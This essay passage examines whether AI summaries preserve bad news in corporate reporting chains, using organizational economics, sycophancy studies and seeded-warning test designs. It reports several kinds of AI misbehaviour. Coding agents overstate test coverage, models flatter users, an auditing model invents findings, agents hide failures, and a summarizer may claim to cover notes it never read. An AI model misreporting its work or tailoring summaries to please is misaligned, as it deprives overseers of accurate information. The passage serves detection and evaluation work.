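Synonyms would rarely mislead a current language model, which is far more capable than much of the software in that study. But writers have a similar incentive. An engineer who learns that notes containing the word "failed" go to the executive may start writing "still testing" instead, and no summarizer can determine from that phrase alone whether the last test passed.

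Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, make this point with a mathematical model. Two regional managers each know something that headquarters does not. One item is a local fact, X, which equals +1 if conditions call for more activity and −1 if they call for less. The other is a personal leaning, T, which is also +1 or −1. Headquarters wants each manager to choose the action θhX, where θ is the state of the whole project and h is how strongly the action should respond to it. The manager would prefer:

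> D = (θh + βT) × X

Here β is the strength of the personal leaning. An AI assistant tells both managers something about θ. Each manager sends a report that nobody can verify, the assistant forwards both reports unchanged, and the managers act. A manager loses by departing from their own preferred action and by acting differently from the other manager.

Suppose h and β are both 1 and θ is 0.5. A manager with T = +1 prefers 1.5X and wants to expand when the facts call for expansion. A manager with T = −1 prefers −0.5X and wants to expand when the facts call for a cut. A report that reveals only "I want to expand" could come from either manager. If the two kinds are equally common, headquarters learns nothing from it about local conditions, even though the assistant forwarded it word for word. An executive who reads "on course for 1 March" has a similar difficulty if some team leads badly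 want the launch and the executive does not know which ones.

If θh is larger than β, both kinds of manager agree with headquarters about the direction and can credibly report the facts. They reveal their personal leanings truthfully only if the expected value of θ is no higher than (1 + γ)β/h, where γ is the weight the managers put on matching each other. Above that threshold, a manager with moderate aims gains by pretending to have strong ones, because this changes what the other manager does. With h and β at 1 and γ at 0.2, the threshold is 1.2. The firm can then do better by having the assistant give a vaguer forecast when θ is near 1.2, because the managers will reveal more.

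In an extension of the model, releasing project information after the managers report can also preserve factual reports that an earlier release would have prevented. A company could, for example, ask engineers for their test results before telling them how much depends on 1 March. Sinchaisri and Wang note that a human intermediary with the same information and the same ability to commit to a policy could do everything the assistant does. The gain comes from what the firm discloses and when, so it is not evidence that people are franker with machines. The model also cannot show how many warnings a real company loses, because nobody in it fears the boss and its managers report on plans rather than trouble.

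Some bad news never reaches the summarizer because nobody thought to write it down. Ray (2026), in *AI Summarized Everything… Except the Real Problem*, describes a project meeting at which the milestones were green and the AI summary reported that the project was on track. Then a developer mentioned in passing that another team had not given its approval, so testing would probably not start that week. The delay did not appear in any report or project record. This is one anecdote from a software forum, but most people who have sat through project meetings will recognize it. A transcript would have captured the remark if the developer had been willing to make it while being recorded.

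The argument that AI can work from raw records is stronger than the argument that people will be franker. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a coding agent's report with the record of its work and looks for common misstatements, such as implying that a test covered more than it did. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same model, given the same records but only a one-sentence request, scored about 13 points lower. Coding agents' records are unusually complete because the software logs every command. Records of an engineer's week are much patchier, so this part of the argument holds only for what machines log.

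### Whether a summarizer adapts to its reader

The students in the first marijuana experiment included about the same number of arguments for and against legalization whichever partner they addressed, but judges still formed different impressions of the original talk. A claim-by-claim check would probably have found nothing wrong with those summaries, so a summarizer that adapted to its reader in the same way would be hard to detect.

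Language models do adapt to the people who use them. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025) reviews work that traces it partly to training on human preferences. In about 15,000 comparisons, matching the user's beliefs raised the chance that an answer would be preferred by about 6%. *PARROT* also describes research on models that hedge and validate to spare a user's feelings. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines a subtler kind, in which a model adopts the user's way of looking at things without openly agreeing. This kind is more worrying in a summary, because the model seldom has to agree with anybody but always has to choose what to put first. An assistant with access to months of an executive's optimistic messages could adopt that optimism in its summaries.

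A user's rank may affect an AI summary less than one would expect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' mistaken opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and did so more after "I believe" than after "They believe". An executive who types "I'm confident about 1 March, please summarize these reports" may therefore get a rosier summary than one who types only the request, which is just as easy.

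Some evidence favors the machine. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a prompt also contained a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models sided with the source more often than with the user. A summarizer's prompt normally contains such a source, the reports themselves. "Failover failed twice, according to the test log of 14 February" contradicts the executive's confidence and gives a reason to believe the contradiction, whereas "some failover issues" is too vague to contradict it. The students' summaries also leaned towards the listener only after a delay, and a summarizer can work from the full text immediately. But the sycophancy experiments mostly concern answers to questions, and the size of the effect on summaries of status reports is unknown.

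Tact is a separate hazard. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player is a human resources officer who writes emails to settle awkward situations, such as a valued new employee wanting a private office that company policy reserves for managers. The researchers collected more than 600 emails by people and models, and had ten models judge them. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied more. When a model rewrote people's emails, they became more formal and empathetic.

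The judges disagreed about tact, which the researchers defined roughly as handling the situation without saying more than is wise. In three of the five scenarios, stronger models favoured more tactful emails than weaker models did. For example, only the weaker models favoured emails reminding the new employee that their salary was higher than before. The stronger models were arguably right, because leaving something unsaid in a refusal is often kind.

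The same restraint in a warning could mean leaving out "payments would stop". Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, since their emails went from human resources to employees rather than upward. The judges were also choosing the email that best met a stated goal. If the goal is to make an executive notice a danger, a strong model may write more bluntly. An instruction such as "the reader would rather be alarmed than surprised" might change the goal, though a company would have to try it to find out.

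A summarizer might also not read everything it receives. An agent told to go through the folder of 343 engineers' notes has much the same job as the file reviewers that Smyth and colleagues tested. It might open 250 and write a page that appears to cover them all. Ordinary software can prevent this by putting every note into the model's input, in batches if necessary, and can print the number of notes covered at the bottom of the page.

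### Whether the executive still opens the original

The last premise depends on how people behave. Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each step an agent takes, so its report often becomes the main account of the work. Executives will probably rely on summaries in the same way, since the summary is meant to spare them the 343 pages. One manager in the workshops looked forward to agents that would let leaders "review in five minutes".

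Checking takes effort even for someone who suspects a problem. When developers challenged an agent's claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. An executive with a dozen doubtful lines to check will not do that every week. People also don't automatically allow for a messenger's bias. In the experiment with 24 students, the summarizers' declared opinions had no detectable effect on what listeners thought the original speech had argued. An executive who knows that the programme manager configured the summarizer may still take its summary at face value.

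A link from each warning to the sentence in the engineer's note would let the executive check it in a few seconds. This would help with softened warnings, because the executive could see that "some failover issues" began as two failed tests and an unknown cause. Omitted warnings would have no link to click, so somebody would have to find them by reading original notes that the summary does not mention.

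An executive may read the whole warning and still overrule it, even if the AI that summarized it has no career to protect. The summary might also weaken the warning. The deaf effect, in which decision-makers ignore or overrule bad news, is stronger when the messenger lacks credibility. An unsigned line in an AI summary gives the executive no person whose credibility they can judge, unless it names the engineer who ran the tests.

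### Two ways to install the same summarizer

Suppose the company could install the same summarizer in either of two ways. The programme manager could run it on the team leads' reports and edit the result. Or the project office could run it on the engineers' notes and the test logs, using the same instruction for every programme, and send the summary to the executive and the programme manager at the same time.

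| Premise | The programme manager runs it | The project office runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection causes the loss | Partly true, and the manager still controls what goes up | Partly true, and the managers' share of the loss shrinks |
| It has no career to protect | Fails in practice, because the manager's career can shape the instruction | Holds if the office has no stake in the launch |
| It gets franker material or raw records | Fails, because team leads still write for the same boss | Holds for what machines log, and is unproven for what people say |
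| It passes on what it receives | Doubtful, because the manager can edit the page | Likely with a strong model, the full text and an instruction to put problems first |
| The reader acts on it | Depends on the executive | Depends on the executive, who can at least open the engineer's note |

Teams may see the project office's version as another audit and report defensively. It also leaves out what the programme manager knows, such as the details of last spring's outage. The company could recover some of that knowledge by letting the manager comment beside the page but not edit it.

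It also leaves nobody in particular to respond. In the experiments with AI teams, a rule that agents should pass concerns upward helped much less than giving one agent the responsibility and the power to act. The nearest equivalent here is a named person who must answer every warning on the page and can postpone the launch. That person would probably start by calling the engineer, which would restore some of the conversation the software firm lost when AI began writing its reports. The engineer might also mention worries they had preferred not to put in writing.

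## Calculating and measuring the effect in one organization

A company can estimate whether a summarizer brings more warnings to its executive by multiplying a few guessed probabilities, then replace the guesses with measurements by testing its own summarizer and managers. The multiplication goes back to economists who tried in the 1960s to explain why large organizations are hard to run.

### The theory of loss across layers

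Gordon Tullock, who had worked in the US State Department for nine years, compared communication in a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane". According to the economics website Econlib, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, hypothesized that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that the distortions often accumulate with each level. People at the top could then end up with an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. His hypothesis was about bodies that do not sell their output on a market, such as government departments.

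Oliver Williamson gave the idea a formula in 1967. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, explain, he defined control as the share α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. If that share is the same at every level, control over an organization with L levels is:

> A = α^(L−1)

The shares of content that survive each handover multiply because a message garbled at one level is unlikely to be corrected at the next. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, 90% of the content survives one handover and 95% of that survives another, which leaves 85.5%.

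The economists Marris and Mueller objected that effective monitoring could stop errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. That is true of managers who see only the page from the level below. But a programme manager who rings the engineer goes back to the original and can restore a warning the team lead dropped.

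Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains were often satisfied with their efforts and believed they had left out only unimportant details. A company therefore won't learn much by asking its managers how many warnings they lose.

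### Four ways to arrange the relays

Four quantities are enough to adapt the formula to warnings:

- r is the chance that an engineer who knows of a problem writes it down.
- s is the chance that a human relay passes a written warning on intact.
- a is the chance that an AI summary keeps it.
- n is the number of relays between the engineer and the executive.

Suppose r = 0.6, s = 0.8, a = 0.85 and n = 3, with a director added between the programme manager and the executive. These numbers are invented.

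| Arrangement | Calculation | Share of warnings that reach the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Three human relays | r × s³ | 0.31 |
| One AI summary of the engineers' notes | r × a | 0.51 |
| Three human relays, then an AI summary for the executive | r × s³ × a | 0.26 |
| A human and an AI summary at every layer | r × (s × a)³ | 0.19 |

The same summarizer raises the share from 31% to 51% in one arrangement and lowers it to 19% in another. The worst arrangement is also the easiest to end up with, because each manager can start using an assistant without asking anyone, while summarizing the engineers' notes requires someone to give the software access.

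With these numbers, most of the gain comes from skipping layers. A single human relay who could read everything would deliver 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the warnings, almost as many as the summarizer. But no person could read all 343 pages closely every week.

The summarizer keeps more warnings than the chain of managers whenever a is greater than s³, which is only 0.51 here. If each manager passed on 95% of warnings, however, the chain would keep 86% of them, and a summarizer that kept 85% would be no improvement.

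Engineers may also write less, or less frankly, once they know a machine reads their notes. The direct summary loses its advantage if 0.85 × r falls below 0.31, which would require engineers to go from writing down 60 of every 100 problems to fewer than 36. A drafting assistant that raised r from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the number of warnings that get through by a sixth in all four arrangements.

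### When the probabilities are not constant

The formula treats s as fixed, but managers may behave differently in a taller hierarchy. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied 9,765 assessments of employees' ideas at a European consumer goods company. Middle managers there passed fewer ideas up when their business unit had a steeper hierarchy. An economic theory by Sah and Stiglitz predicts the opposite, because managers with more superiors can expect somebody else to recheck the ideas they pass up.

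In a laboratory follow-up, participants became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed their efforts would have little effect on the outcome. Fear of criticism seemed to play a minor role. The finding may not apply to warnings, since managers are supposed to reject weak ideas. But if it does, removing a layer would eliminate one point where bad news can be held back and lead the remaining layers to pass on more of it.

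The value of s probably also depends on what the warning is about. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways managers control their staff. Control by measuring results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control by supervising behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. By analogy, "failover failed two of two tests" may be passed up with less loss than "I don't trust this design".

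The multiplication also assumes that all warnings are equally likely to survive each relay. Suppose half the warnings are blunt and survive each relay 95% of the time, while the other half are vague and survive 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but after three relays, 86% of the blunt warnings and 27% of the vague ones remain. Overall, 57% of warnings reach the executive instead of the predicted 51%, and three-quarters of those are blunt. Because blunt warnings are easier to keep, an AI summary at the end of this chain might keep more than its usual 85%.

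Two routes that run side by side can make up for each other's losses. Downs thought that redundant channels, and ways to bypass the middle levels, look inefficient but are necessary for leaders to check for distortion. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate a related remedy, a dual hierarchy, in organizations with 3 to 11 levels. If the company kept its three human relays and also sent the executive a direct AI summary, a written warning would go missing only when both routes dropped it. If the losses were independent, the share that arrived would be:

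> 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.51) × (1 − 0.85)] = 0.56

If the managers dropped every warning that the summarizer dropped, the share would stay at 0.51. The managers would still add what they know about the warnings that arrive.

### The cost of false alarms

A manager who drops a warning may be right to drop it. Sah and Stiglitz showed that when several managers must approve a project in sequence, they approve fewer bad projects but also turn down more good ones. Relaying warnings through several levels has much the same effect, screening out more false warnings but also more real ones.

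Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers know of ten serious problems in a week and write down six, along with 30 worries that will prove unfounded. Each manager passes on 80% of the serious warnings and 40% of the others, while the summarizer keeps 85% and 60%, respectively. After the warnings pass through three managers, the executive sees about five, three of them serious. The direct summary contains about 23, five of them serious.

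The company gains two serious warnings and has 18 more items to check. If each item takes a 20-minute call to an engineer, the checks take six hours a week. A project office has time for that, but an executive does not. An executive who gets all 23 items may start to ignore them. If the longer list makes the executive 40% less likely to act on each serious warning, the advantage disappears, because 0.51 × 0.6 is again about 0.31.

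Engineers may also raise more worries. One of Downs's laws holds that requests for a free service always rise until they exhaust its capacity, and an executive's attention is free to an engineer when the request goes through a summarizer.

### Planting warnings in test reports

The company can measure a and s with seeded warnings, which are known pieces of bad news placed in test reports to see whether they survive summarization. It might take old reports from 41 teams, add one warning to one report, and have the summarizer merge them with its usual weekly instruction and length limit. If the company repeats this with 100 different warnings and 85 appear on the merged pages, a is about 0.85. The company can estimate s by having managers from another department condense the same reports in the time a real relay would have.

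*COVERAGE-TRACE* shows one way to build the test. Karkehabadi and colleagues used fixed rules rather than a language model to write 80 pairs of meeting summaries, and the summaries in each pair differed in one fact. The facts included 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. The researchers also checked that the fact was in the part of the source the model would read. Without that check, a company might blame a summarizer for dropping a warning that the software had cut off before the model saw it.

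Tests of a summarizer should include as many reports as it will handle in real use. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in documents. Detection was unreliable on single documents and collapsed in large batches, where the model gave confident answers and invented findings. The model had to fetch each document from a web address, so the collapse may have come from fetching rather than reading. The study scored only one run for each batch size, and newer models may do better. Still, a summarizer that keeps 85% of warnings from seven reports may keep fewer from 343.

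The model in that study also missed the most plausible errors most often. The seeded warnings should therefore include softened and buried ones as well as obvious ones. A summarizer that keeps "The building is on fire" may still drop "some failover issues".

Human deputies know they are being tested and that nobody will punish them for passing on bad news. They will probably pass on more of it than they would in a real report, which would make s look too high. Tullock suggested that superiors review subordinates' work at random and without warning. Somebody outside the reporting line could pick ten of last month's real pages and read the notes they were based on. This review has no answer key, but the managers did not know about it when they wrote the pages.

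### Rating severity and calculating selective loss

A planted warning can appear in the summary but be worded so that nobody would act on it. To check for this, the company needs readers who don't know which warning the testers planted or whether a person or an AI wrote the summary. These readers list the problems they see, rate the severity of each from 1 to 10, and say whether they would postpone the launch. Other readers do the same with the original reports. The warning counts as intact if the two groups rate it about equally severe.

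Software is a poor substitute for these readers. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' test, where guessing would score 0.5, searching the summary for the exact fact scored 0.512 and counting the summary's words scored 0.609. Other systems first ask a model which facts matter. *SAUCE* (2026), for example, measures what a summary of a conversation covers by having a model extract the most important facts, since a 10-minute recording often yields more than 100. The prompt can steer that choice, so whoever writes it affects the score. Seeded warnings don't need this step because the testers have decided in advance which fact matters.

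Readers may also become less sure of a decision without changing it. In their study of investment decisions, Lee and colleagues measured such shifts with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose readers of the original reports put the chances that the company should postpone, launch with conditions or launch as planned at 70%, 20% and 10%, and readers of the summary put them at 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. For company filings, Lee and colleagues found an average distance of 0.153 between the summary and the original, and 0.050 between readings of the same original. A company should likewise have two groups read the originals, because people disagree even about identical text.

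Every relay leaves out good news as well as bad, so none of these measures shows whether a relay is biased against bad news. Selective loss measures this bias. It is the rate at which bad news disappears minus the rate at which comparable good news does. For each seeded warning, the testers write a piece of good news of the same size and put it in the same place. "The supplier's fault will delay launch by two weeks" might match "The supplier's fix will let us launch two weeks early". A passed test is a poor match for a failed one, because most readers expect tests to pass and would have good reason to leave a pass out.

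Here are some invented results:

| Relay | Warnings lost | Good news lost | Selective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | 15 of 100 | 16 of 100 | −1 point |
| Human deputies | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 12 points |

These results would call for different remedies. The summarizer loses both good and bad news, so it probably needs more space or a better instruction. The deputies lose far more bad news than good, which suggests that they are protecting themselves or believe the executive doesn't want to hear bad news. An executive needs to know about a two-week delay more than about a two-week gain, so a good status summary should lose more good news than bad, giving it a negative selective loss rather than zero.

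### How far to trust the results

If a summarizer keeps 85 of 100 seeded warnings, the 95% confidence interval for a, the true share it keeps, is roughly 77% to 91%. With r at 0.6, the direct summary would deliver between 46% and 54% of warnings. If the summarizer kept 340 of 400, the interval for a would narrow to about 81% to 88%.

The estimate for the human chain is less certain, because cubing s, the share of warnings each deputy keeps, magnifies any error in it. If deputies keep 80 of 100 warnings, s is probably between 71% and 87%, and the chain delivers between 22% and 39% of warnings. A company can avoid this problem by passing each test report through three deputies in a row and counting the warnings left at the end.

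Selective loss is even harder to estimate precisely because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. In the invented results, the deputies' 12 points could be anywhere from about 3 to 21, and the summarizer's −1 anywhere from −11 to 9. With 1,000 warnings and 1,000 pieces of good news, the summarizer's margin of error would shrink to about 3 points either way. Software can easily process that many, but the testers have to write them. Running the same 20 warnings 50 times would mostly measure how much the model varies between runs and would reveal little about how it handles other warnings.

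The company should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or somebody changes the instruction. Measuring r requires other evidence. The company could search the engineers' earlier notes for problems that were discovered later, though this leaves out problems that nobody discovered.

### Design choices

The arithmetic and the experiment in which people shortened one another's medical abstracts both support summarizing the engineers' original notes. How the software shortens the text matters too. In tests by Lee and colleagues, two tools that delete words judged to carry little information changed 43% and 50% of the decisions on company filings, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary AI summary.

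Besides linking each line to its source, the company's software should show readers important sentences that the summary left out. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built software that does this for medical summaries and tested it with three clinicians in 75 reviews. Without the software, the clinicians noticed 50.4% of the omissions. With it, the clinicians, the software or both identified 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. But the clinicians' edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software, so the extra flags may not have improved the final summaries.

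To meet its target on long documents, the software also had to show readers 62% to 72% of the source sentences. At that rate, the company's 343 pages would produce 210 to 250 pages of possible omissions. Lin and Welch let the user limit the number of flagged sentences, which keeps the list short but misses more omissions.

If status reports had a separate, required field for unresolved risks, an engineer who wanted to leave out failover would have to write "none", which is closer to lying than omitting it is. The field should accept free text and "not tested yet", because AI agents hid more failures when they had to answer in a fixed format. Nobody seems to have measured how such a field affects status reports.

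Whoever controls the instruction from outside the reporting line should also control the seeded warnings, since a manager who knew them could write an instruction that catches those and little else. This job will tend to grow, because, as another of Downs's laws puts it, "any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another." A project office that writes instructions, seeds warnings and checks alarms could become an example.

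The company also needs a rule for doubtful cases. The forecasting product that Lee and colleagues studied keeps the original document when a summary leads to a different decision than the source does and an audit can't resolve the difference. For a status report, the executive's page could include the engineer's own three sentences.

### Guaranteeing that critical sentences survive

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, offer a stronger protection than a good instruction. Their method selects sentences from a document word for word and guarantees how often it will keep the important ones. It works in four steps:

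1. People mark the important sentences in about 100 documents.
2. A language model gives every sentence in those documents a score for importance.
3. For each document, software finds the highest cut-off score that would still keep the required share of the marked sentences, such as 80%.
4. The software sorts the 100 cut-offs and picks one that enough documents would pass. If the company accepts failure in 20% of documents, it picks the 20th lowest.

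For a new document, the software keeps every sentence that scores at or above the cut-off. If β is the required share of important sentences and α the accepted failure rate, the guarantee is:

> P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

It holds however good or bad the model's scores are. Poor scores only make the summaries longer, because the cut-off has to be lower.

Kuwahara and colleagues simply asked a model to keep a stated share of the important content when summarizing transcripts of company earnings calls. Only 55% to 70% of the summaries did so, short of the 80% target. Their own method met its targets, but even with the model that scored sentences best, it removed only 37% of the sentences, although experts had marked 10% as important. At that rate, the executive would receive 216 of the 343 pages. That model dates from 2025, and a current one might score sentences well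 enough to cut far more, but the seven-page version requires cutting 98%.

When a language model rewrote the selected sentences, the text was as short as the ordinary AI summaries and kept much more of the important content. But the guarantee no longer holds after rewriting, and any further filter can also invalidate it. When Bedi and colleagues set one threshold for a related guarantee and then added another without recalculating, the software missed 19% to 50% of omissions on average, instead of the 15% they had allowed.

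The guarantee also depends on who marks the sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and a hospital administrator may consider different parts of the same notes important. If the programme manager marks the 100 reports, the method will keep what the manager thinks the executive should read. A language model could mark them more cheaply, but if a related model also does the scoring, the two may miss the same kinds of warning.

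The new reports must also resemble the ones people marked. If engineers change how they write, or the company starts a new kind of project, somebody has to mark a new set. Kuwahara and colleagues got comparable results with 50 documents, so the marking might take a few days.

Even then, a guarantee of 80% allows the software to drop one important sentence in five, possibly including the one about payments stopping. A company can require the software to keep every important sentence, but the text would be even longer. A project office could use that long version as its list of problems to check, while the executive reads the short page.
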